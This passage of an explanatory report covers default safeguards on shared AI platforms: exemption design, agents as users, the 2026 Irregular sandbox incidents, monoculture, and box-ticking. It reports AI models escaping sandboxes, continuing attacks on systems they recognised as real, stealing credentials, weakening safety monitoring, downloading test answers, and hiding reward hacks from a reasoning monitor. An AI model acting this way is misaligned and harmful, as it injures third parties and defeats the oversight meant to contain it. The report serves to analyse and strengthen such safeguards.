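It is hard to say how many teams use a shared platform when they have a choice. The 90% in the 2025 survey is the share of organisations that have a platform, and much of the work there may bypass it.

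### When people go around the rule

DORA warns about the "ivory tower" platform, where a central team imposes rigid standards without asking anyone. Developers often respond with unofficial workarounds or tools that the company doesn't know about. The survey gives no count of these, and developers have good reason not to report their own.

Delay is a likely reason people work around safeguards. One engineer told DORA about the worry that every firewall rule change would take two or three weeks, and said senior colleagues had seen such delays at other large companies. If an experiment takes two days and permission takes three weeks, somebody will eventually run it on a laptop instead of waiting.

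The three-factor model's first estimate was a 36% reduction in harm from a block that teams could switch off. Suppose the insurer makes the block compulsory, so everyone on the platform keeps it, but a quarter of the covered work moves elsewhere. Coverage falls from 80% to 60%, and the reduction in harm falls to 30% (0.6 × 1 × 0.5). In this example, the compulsory block reduces harm more than the optional one only if less than a tenth of the covered work moves elsewhere.

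The platform group wouldn't see this in its figures, because they leave out the jobs that moved to laptops. Enforcement is safer where people can't work elsewhere, for example where a laboratory's software won't run a model for any unregistered job.

Better error messages would prevent some workarounds. In the 2025 survey, clear feedback on tasks was the feature most closely tied to a good experience of a platform, but it was also among the lowest-rated.

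### How to design an exemption

A good exemption lets unusual work go ahead without removing more protection than necessary. DORA recommends that platforms give users a way to "break out" of the standard tools, but notes that this makes the platform more complex. It doesn't describe how this process should work, so the design below is a judgement based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

Suppose a safety researcher wants to know how often a monitor catches harmful answers. That requires a supply of harmful answers, which the platform's filters remove. The exemption might look like this:

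```
exemption: monitor study
  owner:       lead researcher (deputy: lab manager)
  reason:      filters block 40% of the test prompts
  removes:     input and output filters on one model version
  keeps:       network block, request logs, live monitor
  applies to:  one project, up to 20,000 requests
  expires:     30 days after approval
  substitute:  offline sandbox; answers stay in a restricted store
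  review:      platform security and a scientist outside the project
```

An exemption's owner should be a person rather than a team, because when a team merges or disbands, nobody in particular is responsible for its exemptions. If the owner leaves and the deputy doesn't take over, the exemption ends.

A team's reason for switching off a safeguard should identify which safeguard stops which job. If the team says that filters block 40% of its prompts, a reviewer can check the logs, which isn't possible with a reason like "needed for research". The reasons are also useful collectively, because if 15 teams ask for the same exemption, the default probably needs changing.

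The scope should cover only the safeguard that is in the way. This researcher needs the filters off but doesn't need internet access. The request must also define "unfiltered", since safety training may still make the model refuse after the outside filters are off. Access to a model trained without refusals is a bigger permission and should need a separate request.

Expiry keeps old exemptions from piling up. If the platform group grants ten a month and none end, 360 will be active after three years. If each lasts three months and nobody renews, about 30 will be active at any time. If owners renew half of them each time they expire, the average exemption lasts six months and the number settles at about 60. The platform should restore the default automatically and warn the owner a week before, so that the filters don't come back halfway through an experiment.

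A substitute safeguard should address the harm that the original one prevented. The filters stop harmful text from reaching people who might use it or be hurt by it. An offline sandbox and a restricted store prevent much of the same harm by keeping the text inside the project. With the filters off, the request logs will hold dangerous answers too, so they need the same restrictions.

Reviewers should have no stake in the project's success, and they need a deadline, perhaps two working days. If they miss it, a low-risk exemption could start automatically and last a week, while a request like this one should go to a more senior person. When the exemption ends, somebody should compare the logs with the agreed scope. A project that asked for 20,000 requests and used 300 could have had a much smaller exemption.

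All this takes staff time, so it suits safeguards that few people need to remove. Google's rule against unsafe web code drew a handful of requests a week. A rule that drew 80 a week from 50 teams would overwhelm its reviewers, and they would start approving everything.

### When the user is an AI agent

The effort of changing a setting deters some people but hardly matters to a coding agent. If a closed connection makes a test fail and the agent's task is to make the test pass, opening the connection may be the quickest way to do that. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

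The surveys can provide little evidence on this question. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins told Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent.

Agents may also spread whatever is already in a company's code. In *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Viktor Farcic argues that an agent asked to add a feature copies how the existing code does things. If the tests are unreliable, it writes more unreliable tests. This is a practitioner's opinion with no measurements behind it, but it fits how people use these tools, since they usually want new code to match the old. If he is right, cleaning up old files becomes more valuable, because one forgotten file that turns off PyTorch's safe loading could become the model for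 hundreds of others. A safe template would spread just as easily.

The volume of changes makes human review harder. Coelho quotes Anthropic as saying that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. If one change in 500 touched a safety setting, reviewers would have gone from about five of them a day, which they could read carefully, to over 60, which they would probably skim.

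A platform group should keep important settings outside the project's files, where an agent can't edit them. Each agent should have its own login with fewer permissions than the engineer it works for, because an agent that uses an administrator's login can do whatever the administrator can.

Error messages also need more care, because an agent may treat them as instructions. PyTorch's message listed the unsafe fix first, so an agent that tries the suggestions in order would apply it before reaching the safe one.

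Agents also make the exemption form a weaker check. Writing a convincing reason used to take some effort, which discouraged careless requests, but an agent can write a hundred in a minute. Reviewers will have to rely less on the explanation and more on evidence, such as the log of the job that failed. The insurer could let an agent draft the request and attach that log, but a person should own the exemption, and a second person should approve it from a login the agent can't use.

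## What happens when the shared platform itself fails?

A team that never asks for an exemption can still lose its protection if the platform's safeguard fails. This happened in 2026 to customers of Irregular, a company that tests unreleased AI models for hacking ability. Irregular had mistakenly left some test machines connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations' systems.

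A well-run shared platform probably has fewer failures in total than the home-made versions it replaces. But one fault can affect everyone who uses it, and a broken safeguard can go unnoticed for months because it doesn't stop anyone's work.

### One tester, four laboratories

The company Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks for AI laboratories. This gives the laboratories more varied tests than they could build alone and an outside opinion on their models. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

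Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online without either company knowing.

One fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.

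In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python programmers install code from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. A third model, which Anthropic had built for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

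Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So Irregular's environments had mistakenly given models internet access about six months before anyone noticed.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it about a similar case six days earlier. A model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed the same week that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's internal systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

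Google's incidents, which became public in September, also happened at Irregular. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May and reportedly took no information. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four laboratories were part of one issue.

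It is less clear what that one issue was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, which used the matching company name. That scenario can't explain the PyPI package, which came from a different one. The open internet connection is a more plausible common cause, and the matching name made one exercise more dangerous.

Constantin argues that the incidents were mainly a failure to manage a supplier, since four laboratories did not independently lose control of four models. That is a fair account of the open connection, but it understates the role of the models' own behavior. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but now says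 it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

Break-ins were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in two or three days, so rare failures will happen eventually. The break-ins also tended to come hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of attacks the model was supposed to make.

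### OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had another cause

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, in a breach that OpenAI says is separate from the Irregular cases. It began in OpenAI's own test environment, which had no direct internet access. OpenAI had allowed only one connection, to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved to a machine with internet access and reached Hugging Face from there.

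A simple check of the network settings would have caught Irregular's mistake, which left network access open, but probably not the flaw that the models at OpenAI used to break through a network block. The OpenAI breach also matters for the advice to give test jobs an internal copy of common packages. The service that provides this copy needs at least as much protection as the network block, because every sandbox connects to it.

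The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the tests it deliberately ran with internet access. Its prompt named the systems that were off limits but did not explain how the models could use the open internet.

### What central records made possible

Anthropic began searching its own past tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. Without transcripts, it might never have found them. The first two victims it managed to reach had not detected anything.

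Other laboratories benefited too. Anthropic notified Irregular of the fault on 27 July, and Irregular had warned OpenAI and Google by the end of the month. If the four laboratories had used separate testers with the same fault, each would have had to find it alone.

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, but the agent missed a set of them that included the January incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

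Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person about 77 working years at a minute per transcript. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

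The search is good evidence that incidents on this scale were uncommon at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that there were no others, because a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share their blind spots. METR will have wide access to transcripts and staff, and can check whether the search missed any.

### One layer of defence

Anthropic has conceded that its evaluations relied largely on a single layer of defence, so when the network setting was wrong, little else restricted a model.

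Anthropic's new practices for outside testers include keeping the model's access keys outside the sandbox. Several of the other practices correspond to problems that occurred in the summer.

| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | Neither company knew that the machines were online |
| Have the model look for a way out first, under close supervision | Hidden flaws, like the one in OpenAI's package service |
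| Confirm that the exercise has a solution | Models that couldn't reach their target looked elsewhere |
| List the permitted targets and actions in the prompt | Claude had no limits on where to search |
| Monitor each run live, with a monitor that knows the scope | Anthropic found the break-ins weeks or months later |

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone sets up the network wrongly and leaves it open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and a model that then reaches a website may treat it as part of the game.

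Irregular went further and cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, since anyone can register a matching domain after the first check.

### Ten sandboxes or one?

Suppose the insurer has ten AI teams. Each could build its own sandbox, with a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, or all ten could share a better one with a 1% chance. These rates are invented.

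| | Ten separate sandboxes | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of teams exposed | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one team is exposed | 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | 0.05^10, about 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The shared sandbox exposes a fifth as many teams on average, but every failure affects all ten. The better choice depends on how much worse it is to lose ten sandboxes together than one at a time. If a single exposed team costs the insurer one unit, the separate sandboxes cost 0.5 units a year on average. The separate sandboxes would be cheaper only if a failure of the shared one cost more than 50 units, or five times as much per team.

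A leak of test data that exposes ten teams may be about ten times as bad as one that exposes a single team. An outage that stops an insurer paying claims could be far more than ten times as bad when it hits ten teams at once, because customers have nowhere else to go and the same few engineers have to repair everything.

The one-in-ten-trillion figure assumes that the ten sandboxes fail independently, which is unrealistic. If all ten teams build on the same container software, and that software has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten sandboxes fail is at least 1%. The expected number of exposed teams also rises to about 0.6.

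### CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. Computers crashed when they loaded it, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff often had to repair machines by hand.

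CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a new kind of detection rule that had 21 input fields, while the program supplied only 20. When a rule in the update used the 21st field, the program read memory it shouldn't have. Earlier rules had accepted any value in that field, so tests had never triggered the error, and a bug in the company's automated checker let the file through. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to everyone at once, so customers who delayed new versions had no extra protection.

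In a more recent case, Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, failed on 12 November 2026. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to a preliminary count in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). There was no faulty update to withdraw. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected.

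Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the November outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says it could normally handle all three together, but under that load the defect made servers stop responding. The system then automatically redistributed their traffic, and the failure spread from one group of servers to the next (Greenbaum, 2026, *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*).

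The outage also affected some of Microsoft's safeguards, including its security product Defender and its data-protection product Purview. A company that used Microsoft for both work and protection could therefore have had trouble with both on the same day.

Sometimes a bad default causes the platform to fail. In February, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was supposed to remove unused blocks of customers' internet addresses. Haranas reports that it mistakenly treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. About 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total in that service, went offline before engineers reversed the change. The safe default is for a destructive command to do nothing until someone specifies which resources it applies to.

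These cases show how far and how fast a shared fault can spread, but they understate the danger from a broken safeguard, which can go unreported. Users notice within minutes when their computers crash, but they don't complain when a network connection is wrongly left open, because their jobs run as well as before, or better.

### Does variety protect anyone?

Engineers borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer et al., 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had created the same danger in computing. If nearly every computer runs the same system, an attacker needs only one flaw, and infected machines can quickly infect the others. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to treat variety as a security requirement.

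Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing can do harm even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates by its own imperfect judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. They proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but the two together would hire better people if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own judgement would have added new information.

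That theorem depends on firms choosing from a limited pool, so it doesn't apply directly to safeguards. But sharing a safeguard also means losing second opinions. Suppose one shared test misses 10% of dangerous models, while two laboratories' separate tests would each miss 20%. If both laboratories test every model, make unrelated mistakes and share their results, they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they don't share results, each misses 20%, twice as many as with the shared test.

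The main reply to the monoculture argument is that variety leads to more weak implementations. Ten sandboxes need ten groups of people who can maintain them, and most teams have nobody to spare. An attacker may need to break into only one. If all ten of the insurer's teams hold data about the same customers, the attacker is better off with separate sandboxes, which have a 40% chance of including at least one faulty one, than with a shared sandbox that has a 1% chance of exposing every team.

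Variety also produces less independence than one might expect. Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

The events of 2026 support both sides. Irregular's fault affected four laboratories, as the monoculture argument would predict. But tests on separate infrastructure at OpenAI and AISI also failed, because of different mistakes. ComplexDiscovery describes another case, in which the testing firm Frontier Security left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 downloaded the answers to its test.

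For a safeguard that is hard to build, such as a sandbox, one well-maintained version is usually better than several separate ones. The company can then use the resources it saves to build a second safeguard of a different kind, which adds more useful variety than ten versions of the first.

### Who controls the default?

A shared platform gives its owner power even if it never breaks. The owner picks settings that most users will keep, and may choose ones that serve its own interests. Control over defaults can be very valuable. According to trial evidence in the US government's monopoly case against Google, the company paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

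The owner of an AI platform can have reasons to make its default safeguards either looser or stricter. A model provider may lose customers if its filter keeps blocking harmless requests, so it has a reason to keep the filter mild. But it also wants to protect its reputation, which may make it too strict with lawful but awkward subjects. A development kit that sends traces to the company that made it gives the customer a useful record and also ties the customer more closely to the company. These defaults aren't necessarily wrong, but users should ask who benefits from them.

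Users also need a way to challenge the owner, and in the Irregular case outsiders had very little means of doing so. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any more of its clients. Google knew about its own incidents by then. It had decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only in September. Irregular says that it timed its account to follow its customers' announcements, out of respect for their processes. That is normal behaviour towards a client, but it let the companies with the most to lose decide when the public would find out. Their contracts with Irregular aren't public, so outsiders can't tell who was responsible for checking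 the network.

The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since recommended a different approach. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises laboratories to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These practices are voluntary, so a company can still stay silent.

Laboratories also have power over their testers, who need access to unreleased models, because a laboratory can refuse that access to anyone who rejects its conditions. Anthropic used that power well when it asked for better sandboxes. But a tester that depends on a few laboratories for its income may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses one of them. Critics of powerful platforms have had reason to worry before. The day after the 2003 monoculture paper came out, Geer's employer, a security firm that did work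 for Microsoft, announced that he no longer worked there. Microsoft denied any involvement.

Inside a company the problem is smaller and easier to fix. If the group that writes the insurer's network rule also decides every appeal against it, teams have no real way to contest the rule. The insurer could publish the reason for each default and let a manager outside the platform group hear appeals. A small customer of a large cloud company has no comparable person to appeal to, and depends on regulators, competitors or bad publicity.

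### How to limit the damage

A platform group can release updates in stages, as cloud providers advise doing for new rules. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staging works when a fault shows itself quickly. A trial run on a quiet morning would probably have missed Microsoft's defect, which appeared only under heavy load. It would also have been a poor way to find Irregular's. If one run in 23,500 leads to a break-in, a trial of 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of producing one. It is much faster to test the safeguard directly:

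```
before each test job starts:
   try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox
   if the connection succeeds:
      refuse to start the job and alert the platform group
```

This check takes seconds and would have found a direct connection like Irregular's on the first run, but it would have missed OpenAI's flaw because the direct connection in that environment was closed.

When an urgent security fix is delayed, attackers can exploit the flaw on every machine that doesn't yet have the fix. But rushing a fix can also cause problems. In November a patch for serious flaws in the programming language PHP slowed the National Security Agency's classified network, according to reports collected in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). A platform group could still release urgent fixes in stages but shorten the stages from days to an hour or less.

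A monitor can serve as a second layer of protection when the shared sandbox fails. If the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing and the monitor independently misses 10% of the resulting incidents, the chance that both fail is 0.1%. If half of the faults that open the sandbox also disable the monitor, and the monitor still misses 10% of the rest, the chance rises to 0.55%.

A safeguard can easily lose its independence from the system it covers. Hochstein lists an outage at Workday, the payroll software company, in which services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases they were there to protect, and damaged them. Anthropic found a subtler case when it tested its newer monitors on the summer's transcripts. One type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was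 simulated. The new monitors that block actions live caught the incidents reliably, although Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it ran the test.

Network traffic monitoring doesn't depend on the model's explanation. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Taking three days to detect a hacking agent is slow, but far better than taking several months.

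Outside testers can find faults that a platform's owner has stopped looking for. But Irregular was the outside tester, so adding a tester also adds another system that can fail. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the American guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for model tests.

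Someone therefore has to inspect the tester's infrastructure too. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident and got help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its evaluation designs before resuming most of its work. Laboratories could also give testers more time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for careful checks.

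A customer that can move to another platform can survive a long failure, and the platform's owner has more reason to listen to its complaints. After drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March, customers had to move their work to other locations. The move was presumably much easier for those who had prepared for it.

Preparing for a platform failure means keeping logs, tests and rules in formats that other tools can read, and occasionally running a real job somewhere else. The insurer could keep its evaluations in Inspect's open format and rehearse a move to a second cloud once a year. It would also have to set up its network block, logging and guardrail there before running the first real job. Otherwise, a team leaving a failing platform would start work on the new one with the provider's default settings.

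## When do default safeguards turn into box-ticking?

A default safeguard can stop working even when the platform works correctly. The evaluation runs on schedule, the form is complete and the dashboard is green, but nobody acts differently as a result.

Default safeguards are most likely to turn into box-ticking when outsiders can't see their results, when managers judge people by the record, or when a team assumes that the platform has dealt with the risk.

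### Rules that drift away from the work

Sociologists noticed decades ago that many organisations have formal rules that barely affect daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that an organisation benefits from looking the way regulators, customers and the public expect. Following a standard procedure makes the organisation look responsible and helps it avoid accusations of negligence, even if the procedure achieves little.

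General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so following them to the letter would get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the rules but let people work as they need to. They also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the rules and the work and embarrass everyone. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and give the example of hospitals trying to ignore information on cure rates.

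Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and Meyer and Rowan accept that this trust may even bring out people's best efforts. Their paper offers a theory with illustrations and doesn't measure decoupling, but it implies that decoupling should be greatest where results are hardest to judge. A written risk assessment is therefore more likely to become a formality than a network block, because anyone can test the block by trying to connect, while it is much harder to tell whether the assessment made a product safer.

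In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about auditing. Auditors often examine an organisation's records and control systems instead of the work itself, so organisations learn to produce records that auditors can check. Josephine Maltby disputed the idea in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Power himself describes audits as potentially "value-enhancing" in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). An engineer who knows that somebody will read the report may run a better evaluation.

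### When the record becomes the goal

According to a rule usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the insurer's release gate requires an agent to pass 95% of 200 test cases, and the agent passes 184, or 92%. The team can fix the agent, or argue that ten of the failed cases are unrealistic and delete them. The agent then passes 184 of 190 cases, or 96.8%, but still has all its faults. Some of the deleted cases may really have been unrealistic, which makes the decision easy to justify.

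Training can have the same effect on a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model had not become more honest.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

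In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run, although that run was small and not part of any production model. A platform group that judged safety by counting suspicious phrases would have reported that run as a large improvement.

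*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) includes a joke about the same problem. In a convent school cafeteria, a nun leaves a note by the apples telling pupils to take only one because God is watching. A pupil leaves a note by the cookies at the other end, telling the others to take all they want because God is watching the apples.

### When the team stops looking

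A safeguard can also make people less careful. The mobile developers who kept their advertising network's settings felt that the risks to users were someone else's responsibility, and teams on a shared platform have much better reason to think so.

Suppose the insurer's refunds team used to catch 60% of dangerous changes by reading them carefully, and the platform adds an automatic check that catches 50%. If the team keeps reading and their misses are unrelated to the check's, together they catch 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the team stops reading because the platform now checks the changes, the catch rate falls to 50%, lower than before the check was added.

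The numbers are invented, but research on pilots and other operators makes the second outcome believable. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who supervise automated systems. People tended to check the automation less when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone didn't stop it. Software engineers nearly always have competing tasks.

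### One surgical checklist, two results

Surgery provides the best-known comparison between a safeguard that people adopted with support and one that an authority required. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

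*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist for surgical teams. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied what happened after the province told its hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
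| Hospitals | Eight pilot hospitals in eight countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
| Design | Before and after, with no comparison hospitals | Three months before and three months after, with no comparison hospitals |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

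Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. The changes in Ontario were small enough to be chance.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the checklist without really using it. Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, argued this in his editorial *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014). Hospitals reported using the checklist almost all the time, which Leape found hard to believe so soon after its introduction. The pilot hospitals had received training and had local staff leading the change.

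Surgical teams can use a safety checklist without completing it. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (Pickering et al., 2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five hospital trusts in England. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but communicated all the required information in only 55% of those attempts. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

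But the first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Its hospitals knew researchers were watching, and other improvements may have happened at the same time. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four lower-income sites, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four higher-income sites it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate afterwards, partly because its figures included day surgery.

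The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the measured fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations. The study rules out a halving of deaths in Ontario, but not a smaller reduction that would still be worthwhile.

A later trial supports the view that how hospitals introduce the checklist matters. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to their surgical specialties in random order. A platform group can require every team to complete a check, as Ontario did, but it will probably need training and local support to get a result like Norway's.

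### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British air force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, the same kind of argument that OpenAI now wants before a training run.

*The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, examined the aircraft's safety case. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books piece *Normalisation of deviance*. The people who produced it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the task had become essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

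The air force had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Haddon-Cave says that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

An auditor who asked only whether the Nimrod had a completed safety case could easily have missed this, because the aircraft had one. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and an earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster had heard the same complaint.

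AI laboratories could make the same mistake. After twenty training runs without a serious incident, the people writing the safety case for the next run will be tempted to assume it is safe, even though the new model can do things earlier models couldn't.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable", but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for what could go wrong instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. Front-line staff would have a major role in writing them. The Review also led to an independent regulator for military aviation, according to DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement body. An AI laboratory can easily involve the engineers who run its clusters in writing risk cases, but it can't create an independent regulator for itself.

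### A thousand false alarms

Monitors can create a different kind of box-ticking, in which people do look at every alert but stop expecting to find anything. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

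This is a good monitor by most standards, but a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time. Reading them all properly would take 84 hours at five minutes each. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

Rare targets are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At that rate, the company's reviewers would catch about six of the nine real alerts. Later experiments found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer, so part of the problem may be that people answer too quickly.

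*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of studies of prescription software, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety warnings. Many of these overrides were justified, but a habit of dismissing warnings makes it easier to miss one that matters.

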